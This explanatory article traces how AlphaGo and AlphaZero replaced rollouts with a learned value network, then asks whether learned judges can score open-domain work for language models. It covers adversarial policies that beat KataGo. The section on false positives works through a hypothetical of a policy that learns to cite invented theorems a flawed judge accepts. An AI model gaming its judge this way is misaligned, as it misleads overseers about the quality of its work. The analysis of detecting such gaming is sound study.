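# AlphaZero's value network and the use of learned judges to extend self-play beyond games

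## Self-play, rollouts and judges: the basic ideas

AlphaZero is a game-playing program that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, described in December 2017. It started from the rules of chess, Go or shogi (a Japanese relative of chess), learned each game by playing against itself, and beat the strongest specialised programs of the day. For the previous decade, the leading Go programs had evaluated a position by simulating many games from it to the end and counting the wins. AlphaZero replaced these simulations with a neural network that estimates who will win from an unfinished position.

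The value network's estimate deserved some trust because DeepMind trained the network on finished games, and the rules of a board game determine who won. Researchers would like models to improve themselves in the same way at work such as reviewing evidence, arguing a case or proposing experiments, where no rule settles who is right. A second trained model usually has to judge the outcome in place of the rules, and it is far from obvious that a model can do this.

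### Policy, value and self-play in a small game

A game with a pile of four counters is enough to illustrate the definitions. Two players take turns removing one or two counters, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

A policy is the part of a system that chooses moves (or, in a language model, writes answers). *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper on AlphaZero's predecessor AlphaGo, defines it as a probability distribution over the legal moves in each position. Even "take one or two with equal chance" is a policy. The value of a position is the result to expect from it, which depends on the policies the players follow. The same position can have one value when both sides move at random and another when both play perfectly.

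| Counters left | Chance that the player to move wins, random play | Result for the player to move, perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | win |
| 2 | 50% | win |
| 3 | 25% | loss |
| 4 | 62.5% | win |

The percentages come from working backward. With two counters left, a random player takes both half the time and wins; otherwise she takes one and her opponent wins by taking the last. With three left, she wins only if she takes one and her opponent then takes only one, so her chance is a half times a half, or 25%.

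A rollout is a continuation of the game simulated to the end, where the rules determine the result. One rollout from four counters gives almost no information about the position, but the average result of several thousand random rollouts will be close to 62.5%.

Self-play is training in which a system produces its own experience by playing against copies of itself or setting tasks for them. If two copies of the random policy play the counter game, and the winner's moves are made a little more likely after each game, both copies soon learn to take both counters whenever two remain. From then on, leaving two counters loses every time, so both copies learn to leave three. The opponent improves along with the learner, so it always provides a suitable test. Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018) traces the idea to the IBM researchers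 Arthur Samuel, whose checkers program of the 1950s learned partly this way, and Gerald Tesauro, whose backgammon program reached expert level in the 1990s.

### How Go programs judged positions before 2016

A classical chess program looks some moves ahead and then scores the positions it reaches with a formula, mostly a count of the pieces. This method worked poorly in Go, where a player has about 200 legal moves per turn, a game lasts around 300 turns, and a stone from the opening can decide a fight hundreds of moves later. *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (Gelly et al., 2012) put the best known formulas for Go positions at the level of a beginner.

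Rollouts offered a way to evaluate positions without the missing formula. Plaat (2026) recounts in *Learning to Play* that Abramson tried random games as an evaluation for Othello in 1990, and that in 1993 the physicist Brügmann wrote a Go program for a small 9×9 board that played many random games to the end and averaged the results for each first move. The program had no Go knowledge beyond the rules. It played poorly, though better than chance, and the field treated it as a curiosity for ten years.

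What made the method strong was tree search, which means looking ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations and averaging the evaluations found below each choice. Coulom, in *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2006), set out the version that Go programs adopted. Each round has four steps. The program descends the tree it has built so far, picking a move at each position; it plays a rollout from the point where the tree ends; it adds the result to the win and visit counts of every position it passed through; and it adds one new position to the tree. A common rule for the descent, UCT, picks the move with the highest value of

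w/n + C·√(ln N / n)

where w counts the wins recorded for the move, n the visits to it, N the visits to the position above it, and C is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well and the second favours moves with few trials.

In the four-counter game with C = 1, suppose the first rollout follows "take one" and wins, and the second follows "take two" and loses. The scores are then 1.83 and 0.83, so the third round tries "take one" again. If that wins too, the scores become 1.74 and 1.05. The score for "take two" rises while the move goes untried, so after enough rounds the program will try it again. Further rounds extend the tree below "take two" until it includes the opponent's reply of taking both remaining counters, which always wins for the opponent. The search then chooses that reply more and more often, and the average for "take two" falls from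 the 50% of random play towards its true value of zero. Plaat notes that UCT's values have been proven to converge eventually to those of perfect play.

In Go, "eventually" is too far off to reach in practice, because the tree covers only a tiny part of the game and the search relies on rollouts to evaluate everything below it. Even so, tree search made Go programs much stronger. Gelly and colleagues report that the best classical program on a popular Go server was ranked 6 kyu, the level of a middling amateur, and that the tree-search program Zen had reached 4 dan by the time of their writing, within the top 5% of ranked players there.

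Rollouts require a lot of computation. AlphaGo still used them alongside its networks, and Silver and colleagues report a speed of about 1,000 rollouts a second on each processor thread, starting from an empty board. That speed required a crude policy, which took 2 microseconds to choose a move and matched a human expert's choice 24% of the time. Their deep policy network matched the expert more than half the time but took 3 milliseconds. At 300 moves a game, one rollout with the better policy would have taken nearly a second.

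Rollouts are also noisy. The variance of their average is inversely proportional to the number of rollouts, so in an even position the standard error is five percentage points after 100 rollouts and half a percentage point after 10,000. Choosing the move with the best average makes the error worse, since that move is probably just the luckiest. Coulom measured this on a 9×9 board by comparing estimates of a position's value after 128 simulations with the result of a search twice as long. The best move's average overestimated the final score by 37 points on average, while the mean over all moves underestimated it by about three.

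Running more rollouts reduces noise but does not correct an error that all the rollouts share. *Investigating the Limits of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods in Computer Go* (Huang and Müller, 2013) describes an example from a 2010 game in which the program Fuego played Black against a professional. White had two separate groups of stones that any competent player could keep alive, and the professional considered the game decided at move 12. Fuego estimated its chances at close to 50% for another thirty moves, because its simulations played poorly and one group or the other kept dying in them. If the simulations get each fight right 60% of the time, both groups survive in only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of them, so a won position for White looks like a lost one.

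Huang and Müller then built 15 such positions, all lost for Black, and ran the leading programs on them with up to 128,000 rollouts per position. Fuego never estimated Black's chances as low as 30%. Zen, whose programmers had described its rollouts as slow and full of Go knowledge, solved most of the set. The quality of the simulated play mattered more here than the quantity. But Gelly and colleagues warn that a stronger rollout policy can weaken the whole search if it is also more predictable, because it repeats its own mistakes in every simulation.

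### Three jobs of a judge

"Judge" is a loose word, and in discussions of self-play it covers three different jobs.

One approach is to score a finished result. In AlphaGo's training, the reward is zero at every move until the game ends, and then +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Computing this reward requires no learning. A procedure that applies a fixed rule to a result in this way is called an exact checker.

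Another is to estimate the result of something unfinished. Go programs before 2016 did this with rollouts. AlphaGo and AlphaZero use a value network, a neural network that estimates the expected final outcome from an unfinished position (or, in a language model, from a partial answer). It learns by comparing its estimates with the actual results of games.

The remaining step is to decide which outputs become training data. This was almost automatic for AlphaGo's value network. Silver and colleagues took one position from each of some 30 million self-play games and labelled it with the game's result, a win or a loss. The decision matters much more with language models. A common method samples many answers to a question, keeps those that a judge accepts and trains the policy to imitate them, including any that the judge accepted wrongly.

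In Go, the rules determine the result and a network estimates it. In an open domain, meaning a field of tasks with no exact checker for the quality that matters, a learned model has to do the scoring as well. A Quanta Magazine article described this difficulty before today's language models existed, using the example of a self-driving car, whose goal has to balance speed, law and human life and can't be reduced to plus or minus one. The article also said that self-play needs a faithful simulation of the world, which robots lack. Text largely avoids the simulation problem, since a language model can write both an answer and a reply to it without acting in the physical world, but a trustworthy score is harder to get.

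If we replaced the rules of the counter game with a referee who had watched a few games and concluded that the player with more counters at the end wins, self-play would run exactly as before. The value network would learn to predict the referee's verdicts, perhaps very accurately, and both copies would get steadily better at collecting counters. Nothing inside the loop would show that they were learning a different game.

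### The judges used for language models

A learned judge is a trained model whose score is used in place of an exact checker. Researchers usually call it a verifier when it scores correctness.

The most familiar learned judge is the reward model. Developers show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one they prefer, and train a network to score the preferred answer higher. In the usual formula, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the answers' scores, so a lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance. Because the score is trained on people's preferences, it reflects correctness only as far as those people could recognize it.

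A general language model can also grade answers with no extra training. The developer gives it a prompt containing the question, the answer and often a list of criteria, and asks it to score the answer or choose between two answers.

Other judges score each step of a worked solution. Their training labels come either from people who mark each step or from rollouts, in which the developer samples many continuations from a step and counts how many reach the known correct answer. A step judge trained on rollout labels is a value network for partial solutions.

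Some tasks do have exact checkers. Unit tests run a program on fixed inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones, and proof assistant software checks every inference in a formal proof. These checkers can still be incomplete. A program may pass every test but fail on an untested input, and a flawless formal proof may establish a slightly different statement from the one its author intended.

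### False positives and reward hacking

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 300 right. A learned judge accepts 270 of the right answers and 70 of the 700 wrong ones. Its false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that it accepts, is 10%, but 70 of the 340 answers it accepts, about a fifth, are wrong. On harder questions, where the policy gets only 50 of 1,000 right, the same judge would accept 45 right answers and 95 wrong ones.

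Suppose that 50 of the 70 wrong answers the judge accepts cite an invented theorem, and that the judge accepts every such answer but only 20 of the other 650 wrong ones. Training rewards acceptance, so the policy learns to cite invented theorems more often. After a while, its 1,000 answers consist of 200 right ones, 700 that cite an invented theorem and 100 with other faults. The judge accepts 180 of the right ones, all 700 with an invented theorem and about 3 of the rest. Acceptance has risen from 34% to 88%, while the share of right answers has fallen from 30% to 20%.

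This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises the judge's score without raising the quality the score was meant to measure. It requires only a flaw in the judge and enough training for the policy to find it, not intent. The judge in the example never changed, but its false-positive rate rose from 10% to 88% because the rate also depends on which wrong answers the judge receives.

The judge here is frozen, meaning it does not change while the policy trains. Developers can instead use a co-trained judge, which is updated along with the policy and may learn to detect new tricks or develop new errors. In either case, the judge's own scores cannot reveal the decline. Detecting it requires a held-back truth check, a correctness test kept out of the training of both policy and judge and used only to audit them. The questions for any learned judge in an open domain are therefore when it marks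 down a faulty claim and whether it still does so after a policy has been trained to score well with it.

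## How AlphaZero's value network replaced rollouts

In Go, a policy trained against a learned judge for millions of games and kept getting better at winning, which was the real task. DeepMind's AlphaGo, in 2016, averaged a value network's estimate with the result of a rollout. AlphaGo Zero dropped the rollouts in 2017, and AlphaZero extended the method to chess and shogi later that year. The tree search around the value network changed little from one program to the next.

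### One simulation, step by step

For every move in the search tree, the program keeps three numbers. N is how often the search has visited the move. Q is the average of the evaluations below it, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win, so a Q of 0.10 corresponds to winning 55% of games. P is the probability that the policy gave the move before any search. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017), the paper on AlphaGo Zero, every simulation uses the same four actions: select, expand, evaluate and back up.

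To select, the program adds a bonus to each move's Q and takes the move with the highest sum. The bonus is

c·P·√(total visits) / (1 + N)

where the total covers all moves from that position and c is a constant. This does the same work as the second term of the UCT rule, except that P directs the early visits to moves the policy already favours.

Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has visited two moves. Move A has N = 10, Q = 0.10 and P = 0.5, and move B has N = 5, Q = 0.05 and P = 0.3. With 15 visits in total,

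- A scores 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.5 × √15 / 11 = 0.364
- B scores 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.3 × √15 / 6 = 0.340

and the program selects A. Two hundred other legal moves might share the remaining probability of 0.2. Each of them, with a Q of zero and a P of about 0.001, scores less than 0.01, so the search leaves them alone for now. UCT would have tried every one of them at least once.

Below A, the program chooses the same way among the opponent's replies, and continues down the tree until it reaches a position not yet in it. It adds the position (expand) and runs the neural network on it once (evaluate). The network returns a P for each legal move there and a single number, v, for the position. Older programs would have started a rollout here. Suppose v is −0.45 for the player choosing between A and B, which is a winning chance of 27.5%.

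The program then backs this value up the path, including it in the average of every move and reversing the sign for the opponent's moves. A now has 11 visits, and its Q falls from 0.10 to (10 × 0.10 − 0.45)/11 = 0.05. The new scores are 0.30 for A and 0.35 for B, so the next simulation goes to B. A rollout from the same position could only have returned +1 or −1, which would have raised A's Q to 0.18 or lowered it to 0.

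AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for each move in training, which took about 0.4 seconds. It then picked a move with probability proportional to N^(1/τ), where N is the move's visit count and τ is the temperature. If move A has 11 visits and move B has 5, a temperature of 1 gives A a 69% chance and B a 31% chance. As the temperature approaches zero, the program always plays the most visited move. Silver and colleagues explain in the AlphaGo paper that visit counts are less sensitive to outliers than average values are. A move collects many visits only if its average value stays high.

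### AlphaGo: a network and a rollout at every position

AlphaGo evaluated each new position in two ways and mixed the results:

V = (1 − λ)·v + λ·z

Here v is the value network's estimate, z is the result of one rollout with the fast policy, and λ sets the mixture. At λ = 0 the program uses only the value network, and at λ = 1 it uses only rollouts.

Silver and colleagues first trained the network to predict the winner from a position, using records of about 160,000 human games that contained 29.4 million positions. The mean squared error, which averages the squared difference between estimate and result, was 0.19 on the training positions but 0.37 on the test positions, because the network had memorised outcomes. Successive positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same result, so the records held, in effect, only about 160,000 independent results, and the network could predict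 a winner by identifying the game instead of evaluating the position.

To fix this, the program drew each of the 30 million training positions from a separate self-play game. In each game, it picked a random move number up to 450 and played up to that point with the policy that imitates human experts. It then made one legal move at random, to make the positions more varied, and let its strongest policy play both sides to the end. Only the position after the random move went into the training set. With this set, the error was 0.226 in training and 0.234 in testing, so the gap had almost disappeared.

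Silver and colleagues then compared the value network with rollouts on positions from human expert games. One run of the network was consistently more accurate than the average of 100 rollouts with the fast policy that AlphaGo used in play. It also approached the accuracy of rollouts with the strongest policy, using 15,000 times less computation. That is roughly the expected saving, because 100 rollouts of 150 moves each require 15,000 runs of a policy network.

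Despite these numbers, DeepMind did not drop rollouts at once. The equal mixture, λ = 0.5, beat both pure forms and won at least 95% of its games against the other variants. The table gives the ratings in Elo points, where a 230-point lead corresponds to winning 79% of games. In the right-hand column, P came from a policy built on small patterns of stones, which needed less computation than the policy network it replaced.

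| How AlphaGo evaluated positions | Elo with the policy network | Elo without it |
|---|---|---|
| Value network and rollouts (λ = 0.5) | 2,890 | 2,077 |
| Rollouts only (λ = 1) | 2,416 | 1,457 |
| Value network only (λ = 0) | 2,177 | 1,655 |

When both versions used the policy network, the one that evaluated positions only with rollouts beat the one that used only the value network in 61% of games, although the value network was more accurate on individual positions. Without the policy network, the value-network version won 78% of its games against the rollout version, but this evidence is thin because the 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 94%.

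Silver and colleagues attribute the mixture's success to the different strengths of its parts. The network approximates the results of games between strong players that are too slow to use in rollouts, while a rollout gives the exact result of a game between weaker, faster ones. If two estimates have independent errors with the same variance, an equal mixture has half that variance, but if both have the same errors on the same positions, mixing them gains nothing. The win rates therefore suggest that AlphaGo's two estimates mostly had errors on different positions. Part of the advantage may also come from the hardware. AlphaGo ran rollouts on ordinary processors and networks on graphics processors, and every variant had the same five seconds per move, so the mixture could make fuller use of the machine.

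The version without rollouts was still stronger than any earlier Go program. It won 74% of its games against Crazy Stone, the highest-rated of them. A search could therefore rely on a value network alone, though in 2016 this was not yet the best option.

### Trading noise for bias

Unlike a rollout, a value network returns the same estimate every time it evaluates the same position, so averaging repeated evaluations does not reduce any error in the estimate.

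On the scale from −1 to +1, the average of n rollouts from an even position has an expected squared error of 1/n. A network that misjudges this position by 0.2 has a squared error of 0.04, the same as 25 rollouts. If the rollout policy plays well, averaging more than 25 rollouts is more accurate than the network, and averaging fewer is less accurate. Fuego's misjudgement of the two living groups shows that this condition can fail badly. In practice, rollouts had bias as well as noise, while the network had a different bias and no noise.

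The search gives some protection against the network's errors because it averages the network's evaluations over many positions. In the AlphaZero paper, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) contrast this with minimax, the classical method in chess, which values a position by the best line of play for both sides. Suppose a player has four moves, all leading to exactly even positions, and the network's errors on them are +0.3, +0.1, −0.2 and −0.2. The average is zero, the correct value, but minimax picks the move with +0.3 and passes the largest error up the tree. Silver and colleagues suggest this may be why their network worked so well with tree search, though they did not test it separately. Averaging does not remove an error that recurs throughout a part of the tree, and strong Go programs do have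 such blind spots.

At the start of self-play, the value network's weights are random, so its output v is arbitrary, whereas even a random rollout ends in a position that the rules can score. *Warm-Start AlphaZero Self-Play Search Enhancements* (2020) tested the use of rollouts, a related technique called RAVE, and combinations of these with the network during the first iterations only, followed by ordinary AlphaZero-style training. On 6×6 versions of Gobang, Connect Four and Othello, the resulting programs were in many cases still moderately stronger after 100 iterations than those trained without the warm start. At least in small games, then, rollouts can help until the network has learned from enough finished games.

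### The loss, and why the final score matters

AlphaGo Zero used one network with two outputs, the move probabilities p and the value v, and learned from no human games. It started with random weights and played itself, using tree search for every move. For each position it stored the search probabilities π, which are the shares of visits described above, and the final result z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. Training then adjusted the network's weights θ to reduce the loss

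l = (z − v)² − π·log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term trains the judge. If v is 0.6, the term is 2.56 when the player loses and 0.16 when the player wins. If the player wins a share q of many similar positions, the term's average over them is smallest when v = 2q − 1. So if the player wins 80% of the time, training moves v towards 0.6, and the network learns the expected result even though each label is only a win or a loss.

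The second term trains the policy to imitate the search. In the example with moves A and B, the policy gave them 0.5 and 0.3, and the search gave them 0.69 and 0.31. The term is then 0.85, and it would fall to 0.62 if the policy matched the search exactly. The last term, with c set to 0.0001, slightly penalises large weights to discourage memorising.

Silver and colleagues describe this loop as a form of policy iteration, which alternates between estimating how well the current policy does from each position and using those estimates to build a better policy. In AlphaGo Zero, the search builds the better policy, since looking ahead usually finds stronger moves than the network proposes alone. The results of self-play games that use the search then serve to evaluate that policy. The network learns from the search's moves and the game results, and the next search starts from the improved network.

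After 40 days of training, a larger version of AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 Elo with search and 3,055 when it simply played the network's most probable move. As long as search plays better than the network alone, the network has something better to imitate. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the training data as a queue in which slightly better games keep replacing older ones.

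The loss has two targets, π and z. The search that produces π uses the network's own values, so an error in v can pass into π and from there into the policy. But z comes from applying the rules to the finished game, and the network's estimates can't change how the rules score a board. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) notes that z is available only after the game has ended.

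If the network overrates a certain shape, such as a group of stones that looks safe but can be captured, the search will steer towards positions with that shape, just as a policy trained on a reward model drifts towards whatever the reward model overrates. If the opponent then finds the capture and wins, the positions that led there enter the training set labelled as losses, and training lowers v for them. The more often the policy exploits the error, the more corrections the network receives. The judge that accepted every invented theorem received no such corrections, because nothing outside it checked its verdicts.

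Some earlier game programs, including NeuroGo for Go and KnightCap for chess, learned their evaluations less directly than AlphaGo Zero, which compares its estimate for move 10 with the actual winner. They used temporal-difference learning, which trains the estimate for a position towards the estimate for a later one. The last estimate is trained towards the game's result, but that result affects the estimate for an opening position only through the program's own estimates for the positions in between.

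This ties the value network to the results of games the program actually plays, which can differ from the results of perfect play. If a group can be captured but neither copy of the program knows how, the player who owns it keeps winning and the results confirm the network's wrong estimate. Positions that never come up in self-play produce no labels at all. AlphaGo Zero adds variety by mixing random noise, with a weight of 25%, into the move probabilities at the start of each search, and by sampling the first 30 moves of each game in proportion to their visit counts in the search. Even so, Go has far too many positions for self-play to cover.

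Even the exact checker required some choices about rules. Human players stop a game of Go when they agree on who owns which territory, and the usual scoring methods are not well defined on a board where the boundaries are still open. Silver and colleagues therefore trained with the Tromp-Taylor rules, which a computer can apply to any board, and used Chinese rules for the evaluation matches. For chess and shogi, they set a maximum length and counted any longer game as a draw. A few of the labels in those games were therefore set by convention, but the convention was easy to state and the same for both players.

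There is some evidence that the value network learned more than patterns specific to its own games. In the AlphaGo Zero paper's table of prediction errors on professional human games, the network trained by self-play for three days has an error of 0.177, while a network with the same architecture trained on human games has an error of 0.207. A sentence in the main text states the reverse, so this comparison needs some caution. For the human-trained network, Silver and colleagues had cut the weight of the value term to a hundredth, and they credit this and the combined design with avoiding the memorising seen in AlphaGo.

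### What changed besides rollouts

After three days and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero played 100 games against AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in 2016. AlphaGo Zero won all of them, using 4 of Google's specialised chips while AlphaGo Lee used 48. The result doesn't show whether removing rollouts helped, because DeepMind had changed the network, the training data and the training method at the same time.

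Silver and colleagues measured the effect of the network's design separately by training four networks on the same self-play games and running each with AlphaGo Zero's search, which uses no rollouts. Changing from AlphaGo Lee's plain convolutional design to a residual one, in which shortcuts carry signals past some of the layers, added over 600 Elo. Combining the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more.

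AlphaGo Master is a more useful comparison because it had the new network and training algorithm but kept the rollouts. This unpublished version won all 60 of its online games against top professionals in January 2017.

| Program | Position evaluation | Network | Human data | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Lee | network and rollouts | separate, convolutional | yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | network and rollouts | combined, residual | yes | 4,858 |
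| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | network only | combined, residual | no | 5,185 |

The 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero is rated 1,446 Elo points above AlphaGo Lee. Master, which still used rollouts, is rated 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee, and it lost to AlphaGo Zero by 89 games to 11. Master also began its training with human games and used hand-designed input features. Any of these differences could account for the remaining 327 points, so the match does not isolate the effect of removing rollouts.

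The AlphaGo Zero paper shows that a program can play far above human level without rollouts, which is the important point for anyone who wants to use a learned judge where rollouts are impossible, but it does not show that removing rollouts made the program stronger. Testing that would require playing the finished AlphaGo Zero with and without rollouts, as DeepMind did with AlphaGo in 2016, and DeepMind published no such match. The value network plausibly improved so much between 2016 and 2017 that the weak players in the rollouts had little left to add, but this has not been confirmed.

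### AlphaZero: the same method in chess and shogi

AlphaZero kept AlphaGo Zero's loss and search but removed most of what was specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had relied on the fact that rotating or mirroring a Go board doesn't change the game, which is not true of chess. It had also used a new version of the network to generate games only if that version beat the previous best in more than 55% of 400 test games. AlphaZero dropped this requirement and updated a single network continually.

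Chess and shogi allow draws, so z can be 0 as well as +1 or −1, and v becomes an expected result instead of a winning chance. An estimate of zero can mean a certain draw or a position that either side is equally likely to win. The network does not distinguish between the two, and it does not need to in order to choose the move with the best expected result.

Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, with 800 simulations per move and 5,000 specialised chips to generate the games. Training took 9 hours for chess, 12 for shogi and 34 for Go. AlphaZero then played 100 games against a leading program in each:

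| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 | – | 40 |

Plaat observes that only the method carried over between the games, since a network trained for shogi cannot play Go well.

Neither Stockfish nor Elmo used rollouts. Both evaluated positions with a formula that people had written and tuned, and both searched with a fast form of minimax. Stockfish examined 70 million positions a second, compared with AlphaZero's 80,000. These matches therefore compare a learned judge with a handcrafted one, each inside its own kind of search, and provide only indirect evidence about rollouts. Silver and colleagues note that earlier chess programs built on traditional tree search were much weaker than minimax programs. Tree search became competitive in chess with a trained network supplying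 both the values and the move probabilities, but the matches don't show how much of this came from the values alone.

MuZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2019, also replaced the rules inside the search with a learned model of how positions change. It still trained on the real results of games, so the final score remained exact even though more of the system was learned.

### Resignation as an audit of the judge

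Resignation lets the value network's estimate decide the result of some games in AlphaGo Zero's training. To avoid wasting computation on hopeless games, a player resigns when the value of the position and the value of its best move both fall below a threshold. That player is given the loss even though the game was not played to the end. If the estimate was wrong, the training set receives a false label, and the value network is trained to repeat the mistake.

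To guard against resigning games that could still be won, Silver and colleagues disabled resignation in 10% of the self-play games and let the program play to the end. They measured how often a player who would have resigned went on to win, and called these cases false positives. The training program automatically adjusted the resignation threshold to keep their share below 5%.

AlphaGo Zero played 25,000 games in each iteration, so about 2,500 of them ran without resignation. Suppose one player's estimate fell below the threshold in 2,000 of these games, and 80 of those players went on to win. Then 4% of the resignations would have been mistakes, and the threshold could stay. If 140 had won, the share would be 7%, and the program would have to lower the threshold. The paper does not specify what the 5% is a share of, but resignations are the natural reading. The false-positive rate as defined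 for judges of answers would instead divide the 80 mistakes by all 2,500 eventual winners, which gives 3.2%.

This is a real audit because the sample does not depend on the judge. Resignation is disabled in these games regardless of how good the network's estimates are, and the rules determine the result. The check also runs throughout training, so it would detect overconfidence that developed halfway through. The audited games are themselves part of self-play, so this is not strictly a held-back truth check. It also tests only the network's judgment that a game is lost, so a network could pass while misjudging many close positions.

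Other programs relied on a stricter rule for resigning. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), the paper on the program KataGo, describes test matches between a new network and the current one. These games end early only if both networks have put the loser's chances of winning below 5% on each of the last five turns. But two networks that learned from much the same games may share an error, so their agreement is weaker evidence than a finished game.

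The audit in AlphaGo Zero was easy to run because any doubtful evaluation in Go can be tested by playing on. A model that grades legal arguments or research proposals has no such test, so someone has to find the right answers for the audited 10% another way. Even in Go, the audit can miss mistakes because the same program plays both sides. If neither side sees the move that would save a lost-looking position, the player who would have resigned loses anyway, and the audit counts the resignation as correct.

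## Tests of game evaluators against exact answers and hostile opponents

Researchers have used two methods to find the mistakes that both sides share in self-play. In small games, they check the self-play program against a solver, which can compute the right answer for any position. Go is too large for that, so they have trained a second program solely to beat the self-play program.

### Connect Four and Chomp

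Kong, Ram and Yu (2026), in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, trained small AlphaZero-style players on Connect Four and Chomp, which both have exact solvers. In Connect Four, players drop discs into a seven-column grid and try to line up four. In Chomp, players take turns picking a square from a rectangular grid and removing it along with everything below it and to its right. Whoever takes the top-left square loses.

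Every Chomp position is either won or lost for the player to move. Since a lost position has no winning move, Kong and colleagues scored only moves made from won positions, where the right move leaves the opponent in a lost position. The Connect Four solver also rates quick wins and slow losses higher, so a move in that game can count as a mistake without changing who wins.

A second kind of player had an extra term in its loss that pushed the policy towards the solver's best moves. Its search and value labels worked as before. The researchers trained each kind of player three times and then recorded 60 complete self-play games on each board.

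| Game | Correct moves, ordinary training | Correct moves, solver's help | Flawless games, ordinary training | Flawless games, solver's help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 78.5% | 84.9% | 0 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | 60.9% | 94.8% | 0 of 60 | 34 of 60 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | 47.4% | 100% | 0 of 60 | 60 of 60 |

The first player can win on a square Chomp board with a simple method. They take the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copy each move the opponent makes in one onto the other. The ordinary player used this method in sample games on 9×9 and 10×10 boards. No such method works on the rectangular boards, and there the ordinary player's first move was wrong in all 60 games on each board. In the sample games, it played consistently well only near the end, when few squares remained.

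Kong and colleagues measured how often game results contradict the solver, though they did not compare the value network's estimates with the solver's answers. In the Connect Four games, the ordinary player reached 814 positions that were lost for the side to move. That side still won from 117 of them, or 14%, because the opponent missed the winning reply. In training, such a game labels a lost position as a win. The share was only 3% to 4% in Chomp, but this count leaves out won positions that the side to move went on to lose. In the sample games on both rectangular boards, the first player began from a won position and lost, so these results would label the starting board wrongly.

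The solver's help shows that the network could play much better, at least on the 10×11 board, and that the ordinary training signal was limiting it. Giving the network the last three boards instead of one did not help. Even the player with 60 flawless games chose a wrong move in 6 of 35 positions reached by random play, and Kong and colleagues suggest that it may be unreliable in positions that perfect play never reaches. In Connect Four, the solver's help improved the policy, delaying the first mistake from about one move into the game to about five, on average. It did not make the value labels more accurate, as the share of lost positions that ended in wins rose slightly, to 17%.

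These were small training runs. Each Chomp player learned from 7,000 games, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 4.9 million in three days, and longer training might close much of the gap. Kong and colleagues call the ordinary players strong but don't report matches against other programs. The study gives stronger evidence that self-play produces wrong labels than it does that a fully trained AlphaZero would keep playing this badly.

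### An opponent trained to find errors

KataGo, a freely available Go program trained in the style of AlphaZero, is a much harder target. With a modest amount of search, it plays far above human level. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker played only legal moves and could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights. It learned from its own moves in these games, and its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. Otherwise the training resembled AlphaZero's, including its use of the exact result at the end of each game.

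The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which KataGo used, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even stones that cannot survive. The attacker left a few such stones in KataGo's territory. KataGo passed as if the area were safe, the attacker passed too, and the game ended with the attacker ahead. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, and training it took 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. When Wang and colleagues prevented KataGo from passing early, the attacker lost all 1,000 games.

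The researchers repeated the training against the repaired version of KataGo and found a deeper weakness. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling the last empty point next to it. The new attacker places a small group where KataGo will surround it. KataGo's stones link up into a large ring, which the attacker then surrounds from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, as even an amateur would, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the ring.

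This attacker won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo running 4,096 simulations per move. It is not a strong Go player, and human amateurs beat it.

KataGo's value network typically put its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, then collapsed that estimate, often just one move before the capture. A 99% chance corresponds to a value of 0.98, so when KataGo loses, the squared error is 1.98² = 3.92, close to the maximum of 4.

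David Wu, KataGo's developer, proposed an explanation in comments on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved* (2023). KataGo's convolutional network passes information between neighbouring points, one layer at a time. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own liberties to the count from one neighbour and pass the total to the next. If a stone receives a count of three from the east and touches one more liberty, it passes on four. This works for a line of stones or a branching group, but in a ring the total can travel round and include the same liberties again. A ring with five liberties might look as if it had ten or fifteen, and so seem safe.

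Wu supported this by editing positions. When he broke the ring but kept the inner group surrounded, the misjudgment went away. He was more than 70% confident in the general explanation, which also includes the rarity of large rings in the training data.

### More search, other programs and human players

KataGo still lost most games when it searched more deeply. It lost 82% with a million simulations per move and 72% with ten million, which takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware. The attacker used just 600 simulations per move. Wang and colleagues played only 50 games at each of these two KataGo settings, so the exact rates are uncertain.

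Nearly every position below the current one in the search tree contains the same ring, so averaging their evaluations repeats the error instead of cancelling it. The search has to reach positions close to the capture before its evaluations change.

The attack program rarely beat other Go programs. Without further training, it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs, though its search was still predicting KataGo's replies rather than theirs. The underlying weakness was more widely shared. Wu ran test positions through Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and reported that all three badly misjudged the rings.

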